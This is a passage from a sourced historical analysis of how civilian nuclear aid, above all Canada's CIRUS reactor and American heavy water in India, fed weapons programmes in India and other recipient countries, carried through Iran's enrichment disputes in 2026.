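| Canada, February 1960 | Up to 100 fuel elements for CIRUS | By India, with a joint audit if Canada asked | Buy plutonium that India did not want |
| United States, August 1963 | Two power reactors at Tarapur, with enriched fuel | By the United States, and from 1971 by the IAEA | Stop supplying fuel |

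### Fuel, reprocessing and training

CIRUS started up on 10 July 1960. Bhabha had decided that it should run on Indian fuel, and his staff made the first fuel element in June 1959. They sent two elements to Chalk River for testing. The Department of Atomic Energy claims that these were the best rods the Canadians had ever had in their reactor. Williamson, however, describes Canadian fears that Indian fuel would fail. Both accounts may be true, since two good rods did not guarantee that the rest would be good. India made half of the first fuel load, and Canada supplied the rest.

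Indian engineers also had to change the cooling system. NRX drew its cooling water from the Ottawa River and passed it through the reactor once, but Trombay, the site near Bombay, had little fresh water. CIRUS therefore recirculated purified water and cooled it with seawater. Solids from the recirculated water settled on the fuel and blocked the flow, which had never happened at Chalk River. The metal sheaths around the fuel often failed, and algae grew in the tank of emergency cooling water. The staff solved these problems, and by 1963 CIRUS was running at its full 40 megawatts.

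Once India could make all the fuel itself, the 1960 letter mattered even less, because its audit covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel.

India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, dates the first extraction of plutonium from CIRUS fuel at Trombay to 1964. Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. He planned to begin with natural-uranium power stations, use their plutonium in breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume, and eventually run reactors on thorium, which India has in abundance. But India's first power station did not open until 1969, and its first small breeder did not start until 1985. The reprocessing plant was far too early for its stated purpose, but its timing alone does not prove that Bhabha built it for a bomb, since American and British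 planners in the 1950s had also expected to need plutonium as a fuel.

The Indian and American governments both described the plant as indigenous. Leventhal (2005) disagrees in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, saying that a Senate committee found that a secret consortium of American and European companies had supplied it. Paul Leventhal investigated nuclear exports for that committee in the 1970s and later ran the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against civilian uses of plutonium. He doesn't name the companies or say what each provided, and even a plant with foreign drawings and equipment can owe a good deal to the people who built and ran it. The chemistry was no secret by then, since American scientists had described it at Geneva in 1955.

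Indians also received nuclear training abroad. Canada trained staff under the 1956 agreement, and Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2007) notes that the United States let Indian scientists study at its nuclear laboratories. The peaceful-use promises covered the reactor, the heavy water and the fuel, but not the knowledge Indians gained from this training.

### How much plutonium CIRUS could make

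As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. At 40 megawatts, CIRUS could make about 40 grams a day. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. CIRUS would need 200 days at full power to produce that much. If it ran at full power for 300 days a year, it would make 12 kilograms, or one and a half significant quantities.

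Canadian experts who visited Trombay in June 1968 gave the same figure. They thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year if it wanted to, according to declassified telegrams reported in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). They were also alarmed that fuel had spent only a short time in the reactor. The longer fuel stays in, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes that are less suitable for weapons, so fuel removed early contains better bomb material. The early removal was a reason for suspicion but did not prove that India planned to build a bomb, because metal fuel of this kind cannot stay in a reactor for very long anyway.

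Twelve kilograms a year was an upper limit, and estimates of what CIRUS actually produced vary widely. In January 1972 State Department analysts judged that India could make 20 to 30 weapons. This would have required CIRUS to run close to its limit every year from 1963, and each weapon to contain less than 8 kilograms. The 1986 article in Foreign Policy estimated that India had accumulated enough for only 5 to 10 bombs, even though CIRUS had run for another fourteen years by then. The estimates may not count the same things, but either would have left India with plenty of plutonium for one test.

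### From plutonium to a test

Nehru called the bomb a "symbol of evil" and wanted a peaceful programme, but he also said that pious sentiments would not stop India if it were compelled to use atomic energy for other purposes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018) traces Indian interest in a bomb to China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964. India began to separate plutonium at Trombay that same year.

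Bhabha argued publicly that nuclear weapons could deter a much stronger country. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru, opposed a bomb, but Bhabha persuaded him to consider peaceful nuclear explosions for engineering. In February 1965 Bhabha told George Ball, the American under secretary of state, that India could make a device in eighteen months, or in six with an American blueprint. He hoped for help through Project Plowshare, the AEC's programme for using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, but the United States refused. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, and Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister.

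American officials became concerned again in 1970, when Pakistan was considering a United Nations resolution against peaceful nuclear explosives because it thought India might soon test one. On 16 November in Bombay, American diplomats warned the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in writing that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons", and that the United States would not regard exploding CIRUS plutonium, for any purpose, as a peaceful use. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

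Canada delivered a similar warning at a higher level. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that Canadian officials described it to American diplomats in March 1972. Information on Indian plutonium production had stopped coming about eighteen months earlier, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had then told India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Gray, who had negotiated the 1960 letter, was less worried. He had just visited India and thought there was no chance of a test while Gandhi and Homi Sethna, the new head of the Indian Atomic Energy Commission, were in office. An American science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray.

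Gray was wrong. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* dates Gandhi's authorisation to 7 September 1972. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme whom the National Security Archive quotes, thinks the decision was more gradual. In his account, Gandhi supported the idea in principle by late 1971, scientists began intensive work on the components in the spring of 1972, and she approved the final preparations in September. Six days before 7 September, American officials finished an interagency study, *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), which concluded that India could test at short notice but found no firm sign that anyone had given the order.

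About 75 scientists and engineers under Raja Ramanna designed and built the device at Trombay. The army dug a shaft about 100 metres deep at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The test on 18 May 1974 had a yield equivalent to 8,000 to 12,000 tonnes of TNT, according to the Wisconsin Project. The test surprised the United States. In their own review, the intelligence agencies blamed the low priority the Nixon administration had given India, and judged that in 1972 they should have put the odds of a decision to test at 60 to 40 rather than even.

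Scholars disagree about what Gandhi wanted from the test. *The Imagined Arsenal* describes views ranging from the idea that a weapons strategy lay behind the whole early programme to the idea that she was responding mainly to domestic politics and foreign policy. Ramanna said that for the scientists the test was a matter of prestige, and that deterrence came much later. India took more than two decades after 1974 to build a usable arsenal, which gives his account some support.

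### The argument over "peaceful"

On the day of the test, Kewal Singh, the Indian foreign secretary, telephoned David Schneider, the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy. According to Schneider, Singh said that India was absolutely opposed to military uses and saw great possibilities in mining. Singh also said that India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons, not because India wanted them.

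In their legal case, American officials argued that an explosive that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so a country that develops one has developed a weapon. Abraham and Ramana agree that there is no inherent technical difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon. The officials added that any other reading would conflict with American obligations under the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act.

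India had never joined the NPT, however, so a definition that the treaty's members had accepted in 1968 did not bind it. One party to a contract also could not change its meaning by sending a warning fourteen years later. The negotiators had left "peaceful purposes" undefined in 1956, and the United States then set off nuclear explosions for years under Plowshare that it called peaceful. The NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1972 American officials studied whether to offer India a peaceful nuclear explosion service, though Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary of state for the region, thought India was very unlikely to accept.

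The negotiators of the 1950s could have banned nuclear explosives of any kind. They did not, so India had a respectable case based on the wording. But the word "peaceful" did not describe the device very well. Ramanna later admitted that the test "was a bomb" and was "not all that peaceful", and India never used a nuclear explosion for mining or digging.

Schneider, an American official, believed India had not lied about its general intentions. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable to his ambassador on the day of the test, he reviewed Indian officials' public statements about nuclear explosives and found "no dissimulation" in them. The officials had spoken of studies without saying what India would do.

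### The American heavy water

In the same cable, Schneider recognised that the United States had a problem if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, because of the heavy water and the 1970 warning. But Leventhal, then a Senate aide, recalls that an AEC official telephoned him in May 1974 to assure him that the United States had "absolutely nothing to do with it". The official said the plutonium had come from a Canadian reactor, so the problem was Canada's.

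This was false, and the AEC's own staff knew it. By 12 August a division of the agency was urging the government to raise the issue of the heavy water with India. In the AEC's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), the division's director argued that India had apparently done exactly what the United States had warned it against, and that silence would undermine the principle that no nuclear explosion is peaceful. But he wanted to wait to raise the issue until the United States had finished seeking India's assurances about Tarapur.

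The legal annex to Sisco's 1972 paper helps explain this caution. It had predicted that any plutonium for an Indian explosion would probably come from CIRUS, the only American-assisted reactor in India not subject to inspection. The annex said that the only effective penalty under the nuclear agreements would be to stop sending enriched uranium to Tarapur, which the United States could already inspect, and that India might then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the loan for the power station.

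Leventhal says that Washington covered up its role and let Canada "take the fall". The claim of a cover-up is somewhat exaggerated. The AEC's paper says that the American supply was widely known in 1974 because the Canadians had made a point of mentioning it in public. Officials had, however, told Congress otherwise.

In 1976 the Senate committee confronted the State Department with the sale. According to Leventhal, the department answered that the American water had leaked out at 10 percent a year, so none was left after ten years, when India produced the plutonium for the test. The water would all have been gone by then only if the reactor lost a tenth of the original stock every year; if it lost a tenth of what remained each year, about 35 percent would have been left. Canada told the committee that the loss was less than 1 percent a year, which would leave more than 90 percent after ten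 years. The reactor's designers had expected a loss of only 0.3 percent.

India had been making its own heavy water since 1962 and could in principle have replaced the American supply with it. That would have been a better argument than the one Leventhal says the State Department used.

Canada had responded much faster, cutting off nuclear trade with India after the test, including fuel and equipment for the power reactors it was helping to build in Rajasthan. It later offered to resume trade if India accepted peaceful-use conditions on other facilities. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, India chose in 1976 to accept an expensive delay to the second Rajasthan reactor instead. The Soviet Union, which had privately tried to discourage the test, did not criticise India afterwards and took over much of the supply, under safeguards.

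The United States continued to send fuel to Tarapur for several years. Congress, angry at what the committee had found, passed a law in 1978 that required countries to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection as a condition of American supply. Other exporters eventually adopted similar rules. Even before that, the test had deprived India of much of the foreign technical help its civilian programme depended on, as the National Security Archive notes.

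### How much India owed to its suppliers

Foreign governments provided the parts of the CIRUS project that India would have found hardest to replace in the 1950s. Canada contributed a proven design, much of the engineering, half of the first fuel, and experts who helped start the reactor. The United States supplied all the heavy water. Foreign companies had at least some part in the reprocessing plant.

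Indian scientists and engineers did much of the rest. They refined uranium metal, made reliable fuel, redesigned the cooling and solved problems that the Canadians had never had. They ran the reprocessing plant and designed the explosive device themselves. They also built a larger heavy-water research reactor at Trombay, the 100-megawatt Dhruva, without a foreign supplier. Indian officials have good reason to describe this as self-reliance, although Dhruva started in 1985, twenty-five years after CIRUS, and its builders had learned from running the earlier reactor.

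The American heavy water probably saved India less time than one might assume from the argument over it. A German company built India's first heavy-water plant, at Nangal, which began production in 1962 and steadily made 10 to 12 tonnes a year in later decades. At that rate it could have filled CIRUS in about two years, so without the American sale the reactor might have started in 1964 or 1965. India had separated plutonium for eight years before Gandhi approved a test, so a delay of four or five years might not have changed the date of the explosion.

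The reactor mattered more, because without the Canadian gift India would have had to design a large heavy-water reactor from scratch or find another supplier, perhaps one that wanted inspection. Either course could have taken a decade. In 1965, Bhabha could promise a device in eighteen months only because Trombay had plutonium. Shastri could much more easily have refused a proposal that first needed a new reactor.

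Better contracts would not have removed India's technical skills, and they might not have prevented diversion. In 1972 the Canadian Atomic Energy Control Board thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. But India would then have had to hide the diversion from inspectors for years, whereas the actual contracts let it stockpile the plutonium openly and decide later how to describe the explosion.

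Many Indians would object to treating the 1974 test as the misuse of a gift. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that India was one of the few countries to begin a nuclear programme for explicitly peaceful purposes, when the only uses of nuclear energy the world had seen were the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its government also thought it unfair that countries with large arsenals should decide which explosions others could carry out. That complaint is reasonable, but it does not settle what India had promised Canada, which had no bomb of its own and had asked only that the reactor serve peaceful purposes.

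### The end of CIRUS

CIRUS continued to make plutonium after the test. By 1998, Indian officials reportedly said that the country had made about 25 plutonium bomb cores since the mid-1970s from the fuel of two reactors, evidently CIRUS and Dhruva. India later refurbished CIRUS at a fraction of the cost of a new reactor.

The old promises came up again in 2005, when the United States began to negotiate a new nuclear agreement with India. Leventhal argued that India should first declare CIRUS civilian and put its plutonium under safeguards, or an equal amount from Dhruva if the CIRUS plutonium was already in warheads. In February 2006 the head of India's Department of Atomic Energy instead recommended keeping both reactors away from inspectors because of the country's "strategic need". The United States accepted India's final plan, which left Dhruva uninspected and promised to close CIRUS,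 and India went on to win an exemption from supplier rules in 2008. India shut CIRUS down in 2010, fifty years after it had started, and kept the plutonium it had produced.

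## Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Taiwan, South Africa and other recipients

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in an imported research reactor. Most of the other countries that accepted civilian nuclear help and then worked on a bomb sought their material elsewhere. Israel made plutonium in a second, secret reactor, while South Africa and Pakistan enriched uranium in their own plants. The civilian help mostly contributed trained people. In Israel and Iran, a small American reactor also gave the government a respectable explanation for some of its other nuclear work.

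### Taiwan's version of CIRUS

Taiwan came closest to repeating what India had done. In the late 1960s Canada agreed to sell it a heavy-water reactor of the same type and power as CIRUS. The Taiwan Research Reactor started up in 1973 and could make about as much plutonium as CIRUS. Unlike CIRUS, it was open to IAEA inspectors, but the publisher's summary of David Albright's book on Taiwan's weapons programme, on the Barnes & Noble website, calls the reactor the programme's central feature. Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly if its leaders decided to.

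To get plutonium, Taiwan would have had to remove used fuel without the inspectors noticing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), an American team and an IAEA inspector found signs in January 1977 that officials had concealed an extra exit port in the used-fuel cooling pond, through which staff could have taken fuel rods for secret reprocessing. The Taiwanese had also been in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology, although their government had promised to give up all such work. The State Department demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and redirect its nuclear research, and in April the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave in.

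In late summer 1978 another inspection team found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and the Americans pressed harder. President Jimmy Carter was about to end official relations with Taiwan and recognise the government in Beijing, but Taiwan would still need American weapons and security guarantees. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He was probably right, but he complied. Even so, the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes secret American confrontations with Taiwan in three successive years, after which Washington was still unsure whether the work had stopped.

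The United States made Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return separated plutonium that American suppliers had provided for research. In the late 1980s Taiwan tried again to set up a secret separation plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at the nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988, and the Americans had the reactor shut down that year. Inspectors had found useful evidence, but the programme ended because Taiwan needed American protection, whereas India had no comparable dependence on Canada or the United States.

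### Israel: Soreq and Dimona

Israel signed an agreement for cooperation with the United States on 12 July 1955. Its scientists initially wanted more than a small research reactor. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) recounts that Ernst David Bergmann, chairman of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, asked Lewis Strauss in July 1956 for help with a 10-megawatt natural-uranium reactor and for 10 tons of heavy water. The U.S. AEC replied in September that this would require a new agreement with stricter safeguards, because such a reactor could make plutonium. Israel dropped the request. Six months earlier, the AEC had sold India twice as much heavy water without any inspection.

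Israel got a reactor from France despite the AEC's firmness. That same September, the French atomic energy commission agreed in principle to sell Israel a small reactor, and by 1957 the deal had grown into a secret contract for a much larger one near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The French foreign minister later told the Americans that the Dimona reactor was a replica of the plant at Marcoule, where France made plutonium for its own weapons. He said France was to supply the raw materials and take back any plutonium. In June 1959, Norway secretly agreed to sell Israel the reactor's heavy water through Britain.

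In 1957 Israel also returned to the original American offer. The American company AMF Atomics built a one-megawatt swimming-pool reactor at Nahal Soreq, which started up at a public ceremony in June 1960. American officials inspected it at first, and the IAEA took over in the mid-1960s. This kind of reactor makes hardly any plutonium. The Nahal Soreq reactor must have given Israeli staff some practice, but they were also working with French engineers on a far bigger project.

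Cohen and Burr argue that by 1958 Israeli planners saw the American reactor as "camouflage" for Dimona. It is unclear how much the camouflage helped, since the French and Israelis kept their contract secret anyway. American diplomats first heard of Dimona from an American businessman in the summer of 1960. During a helicopter flight that September, an Israeli official told the American ambassador that the distant site was a textile plant. By December, American intelligence had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. The National Security Archive points out that, according to a separate intelligence report that year, Dimona would include a plant to separate plutonium, which a civilian research centre would not have needed.

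Soreq helped Israel respond to American pressure for inspections of Dimona, a use its American suppliers had not intended. In September 1962, while the Kennedy administration was pressing for a second visit to Dimona, two AEC scientists came to inspect Soreq. According to the Wilson Center, their hosts took them to the Dead Sea and "spontaneously" invited them to look round Dimona on the way back. They had about 45 minutes, did not see the whole installation, and left with the impression that it was a research reactor. American officials were sceptical about the circumstances, but Israel could now say that American inspectors had visited Dimona.

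In February 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that a reprocessing plant at Dimona was finished or nearly finished, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, dates Israel's first bomb to that year. The IAEA has never inspected Dimona.

### South Africa: SAFARI-1 and home-made enrichment

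South Africa had been mining uranium for the American and British weapons programmes since the early 1950s, so it was an obvious partner. It signed a fifty-year agreement with the United States in 1957. In 1965, the American company Allis-Chalmers delivered a 20-megawatt research reactor, SAFARI-1, and fuel enriched to 90 percent, as NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* records. The reactor stood at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, and the IAEA inspected it.

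South Africa could have used the fuel directly in a bomb, but seems never to have done so. Its scientists developed their own enrichment method, spinning uranium gas at high speed through fixed tubes, and built an uninspected pilot plant next to Pelindaba. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, staff withdrew the first small quantity of highly enriched uranium from this "Y-plant" on 30 January 1978. Six months earlier, a Soviet satellite had spotted shafts for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. South Africa covered the shafts with concrete under international pressure, but went on to build six bombs, which it began to dismantle in 1989.

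American training probably mattered more than the reactor. The Nuclear Museum quotes A. J. Roux, the head of South Africa's nuclear agency, as saying in 1966 that the country owed its progress "in large measure" to American training and assistance. Roux still wanted American fuel and goodwill, so he had reason to be generous with credit. But the Institute for Science and International Security also credits the people who trained in the United States and Europe, and calls the civilian foundation "undoubtedly important" to the weapons effort. Nobody has worked out how much longer South Africa would have taken to build a weapon without that help.

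The SAFARI-1 research reactor also gave the uninspected Y-plant a civilian use. The United States stopped sending fuel in the mid-1970s, and South Africa later made its own from Y-plant uranium. The reactor was meant to keep South Africa dependent on a supplier, but it gave the country a reason to enrich uranium itself, as a research reactor later did in Iran.

### Pakistan and the Dutch centrifuges

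Pakistan's civilian programme looked much like those of other American partners. The United States supplied a five-megawatt swimming-pool reactor near Islamabad, which started up in 1965 under IAEA inspection. Canada built a heavy-water power station at Karachi, which was also inspected. Pakistani scientists, among them Munir Ahmad Khan, trained at American laboratories. Khan studied at Argonne in the 1950s and ran the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from 1972.

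The uranium for Pakistan's bomb came from the work of Abdul Qadeer Khan, not from any of this. Khan, a metallurgist unrelated to Munir Khan, had studied in Europe. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes with far less electricity than the wartime American method. Khan copied the designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. He went home in 1975, and Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta that no inspector has ever visited.

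Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister who backed A. Q. Khan, had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to have a bomb if they had to. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998. The United States made a small contribution, because Munir Khan's commission worked on the bomb's design and employed many of the scientists who had trained abroad. But enrichment, the hardest step, relied on a European commercial secret that was unrelated to Atoms for Peace and that export terms for research reactors could not have protected.

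### Iran and the American reactor

Iran signed its nuclear agreement with the United States in March 1957. The agreement provided technical help, cooperation on research and the lease of enriched uranium (Nikou 2010, in *Iran Primer*). The motive was mainly diplomatic. According to Glick-Unterman, in *Atomizing Iran*, the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted American support for economic and military development, and a presidential envoy advised the United States that month to provide it. The nuclear agreement was a cheap way to support the Shah and keep Iran on the Western side.

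Glick-Unterman also suggests that Eisenhower may have foreseen the spread of nuclear weapons and accepted it as a way to deter the Soviet Union. His main evidence is a warning, cut from a draft of the 1953 speech, that the free world would be helpless if American arms factories were badly damaged. That is an argument for protecting the factories, and it is weak evidence that Eisenhower wanted Iran to have a nuclear bomb.

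The reactor arrived ten years later, in 1967. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the United States supplied a five-megawatt light-water reactor, 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells (shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control). The fuel was weapons-grade, but it amounted to only about a fifth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. NTI puts the reactor's maximum plutonium output at 600 grams a year. At that rate, it would take more than thirteen years to make 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

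Iran signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, which obliged it to open all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, a much broader commitment than India ever made. The Shah then planned many power stations. American officials had qualms about supplying him, according to History News Network's *It was Uncle Sam who first gave Iran nuclear equipment*, but training went ahead. In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed with Iran's atomic energy organisation to train Iranian scientists to master's level. Ali Akbar Salehi, who later ran that organisation for the Islamic Republic, received his doctorate in nuclear engineering from MIT in 1977.

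The United States stopped supplying fuel for the reactor after the 1979 revolution. Argentina converted the reactor in 1987 to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and later supplied 115.8 kilograms of it under safeguards. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium pellets in the reactor and reprocessed them without telling the IAEA. They separated only tiny amounts of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, but this was the clearest case of Iran using the American-supplied reactor for work it hid from inspectors.

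Iran got its centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had begun selling the technology abroad. According to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities*, Iran allegedly paid his network $3 million in 1993 for 500 unassembled centrifuges and the design of a more advanced model. The unassembled centrifuges descended from the machines Khan had studied in the Netherlands. Iran's enrichment technology therefore came originally from the theft from Urenco, although an American university had trained at least one of the men who later ran the programme.

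### Why Iran enriched uranium to 20 percent

By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running low. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor* describes a swap the IAEA proposed that October. Iran would hand over most of its low-enriched uranium, and Russia and France would turn it into fuel for the reactor. Iran agreed, then refused. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself, saying the reactor needed it.

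The need for fuel was real, but uranium enriched to 20 percent is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, engineers have to remove 965 of the other atoms, leaving 35 in total. To reach about 90 percent, they have to remove only 27 more. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, a country with 20 percent enriched uranium has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade.

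When AEC staff settled on the 20 percent limit in 1954, they assumed that customers would lease the fuel from the United States. Because of that limit, a customer that could no longer buy the fuel but could enrich uranium itself had a civilian reason to enrich to just below the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

Many people doubted Iran's explanation at the time. Early in 2010, The New York Review of Books noted that the IAEA had for the first time stated outright that Iranian work might be related to a nuclear warhead for a missile. Iran did eventually make some fuel. In 2021 it produced two plates of a new type for the reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). It made them using uranium metal, and working uranium metal is a skill a country would also need to make the core of a bomb.

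The quantities are harder to explain. The 115.8 kilograms from Argentina had kept the Tehran reactor running for well over a decade. By June 2025 Iran had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, counting only the gas. It also had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, which the reactor's fuel did not require. Iran first reached that level in 2021, three years after the United States left the 2015 agreement that had limited Iranian enrichment. In the example above, only about 12 atoms remain at 60 percent, so almost all the enrichment work is done.

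### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. In *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Murphy (2026) reports that the two governments said Iran was too close to being able to make a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Both statements can be true, because a country can accumulate the material for a bomb without deciding to build one. According to the Associated Press (2025), the IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for as many as ten bombs.

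The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the location of the uranium remained uncertain. The IAEA believed that Iran kept the most enriched part in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but its inspectors have not been able to check since the bombing started. The bombing also prevented them from visiting a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the planned visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

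The IAEA's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, listed the American-supplied reactor among thirteen declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not affected (IAEA 2026). The strikes had damaged the plant at Isfahan that made the reactor's fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*. Deccan Herald's *How the United States helped create Iran's nuclear program* calls the reactor's significance mainly symbolic, since it plays no part in enrichment. But the IAEA could not monitor the hot cells that the United States had supplied with the reactor, and could not confirm whether anyone was using them for reprocessing.

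The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire stopped the fighting on 8 April, and on 18 June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. American officials who read a draft to reporters said that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran would then have to enrich the uranium again before it could make a bomb. The two sides did not agree on the details by the 17 August deadline.

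By December 2026 there was still no agreement. On 12 November President Donald Trump said the United States did not need one, and moved Vice President JD Vance from the negotiations to domestic issues. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for urgent access. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests the agency was worried Iran might be moving uranium towards the uninspected enrichment plant, though the traffic alone does not prove this.

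At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power station, which Russia had helped to build. The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insisted that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 6 December, Iranian state media quoted the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that Iran was willing to negotiate if the United States was sincere, but also ready for another war (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

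Iran had therefore kept material that could become a bomb where nobody from outside the country could inspect it. The 1957 agreement contributed only a little to this. Without the American reactor, Iran would have lacked its best argument for enriching to 20 percent, and perhaps some experienced staff. It would still have had Khan's centrifuges and could have found another argument, as it did for 60 percent.

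### Recipients that stopped short of a bomb

Brazil bought an American swimming-pool reactor in the 1950s. Its military government later ran a secret programme alongside the inspected civilian one, and the navy developed its own centrifuges. Robichaud counts Brazil among the countries with active weapons programmes that stayed out of the NPT. Civilian presidents ended the weapons work around 1990, and Brazil joined the treaty in 1998. Some of the people in the secret programme had surely trained in the civilian one, but the enrichment technology did not come from the American reactor.

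South Korea started its first American research reactor in 1962. In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee began a weapons programme and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power stations and raised doubts about the alliance, and Park gave up the purchase in 1976. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 from uranium they had irradiated in a second American research reactor.

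Yugoslavia got more of its nuclear technology from other suppliers than from the United States. Its main research reactor, at Vinča near Belgrade, came from the Soviet Union, and Norway helped with reprocessing. The United States supplied a small reactor at Ljubljana in 1966. Yugoslav leaders twice took up the idea of a bomb and dropped it, and they never built a reprocessing plant large enough for one. Romania, which had an American research reactor, secretly extracted a very small amount of plutonium in the 1980s, and the IAEA found out only in the 1990s.

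Denmark, Greece, Venezuela and most other buyers of American research reactors are not known to have tried to build a bomb.

### Four routes from civilian help to weapons work

A country can appear more than once in the table below, for example if its engineers trained in the United States and got their centrifuges from Khan. The evidence is strongest for diverted material, which inspectors can sometimes measure, and weakest for training, which leaves nothing comparable to measure.

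| Route | Where it occurred | What the weapons work gained | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted material | India; attempted in Taiwan; tiny amounts in Iran, South Korea and Romania | Plutonium from research reactors | Well documented, but only India made a bomb this way |
| Trained people | India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran; probably Brazil | Scientists and engineers with nuclear experience | Very likely, but hard to measure because many also trained in Europe or at home |
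| Cover for secret work | Israel; to some extent Iran | In Israel, an open programme beside Dimona; in Iran, a civilian reason to enrich to 20 percent | Cohen and Burr make the case for Israel; Iran did need fuel, but made far more enriched uranium than the reactor required |
| No traceable link | Denmark, Greece, Venezuela and most other buyers; also the centrifuges in Pakistan and Iran | Nothing known from the American programme | The centrifuge designs came from Urenco through Khan |

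## How inspection and export rules were built and tightened, 1954 to 2026

Soviet diplomats pointed out the main danger in Atoms for Peace less than five months after Eisenhower's speech. On 27 April 1954 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, handed John Foster Dulles a note arguing that nuclear power stations would also produce weapon material, so spreading them would increase the world's supply of it. *History of the IAEA*, by the former IAEA official David Fischer, quotes Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic matters. Smith recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop the material from spreading, the best answer Smith and his colleagues had was that "ways could be found".

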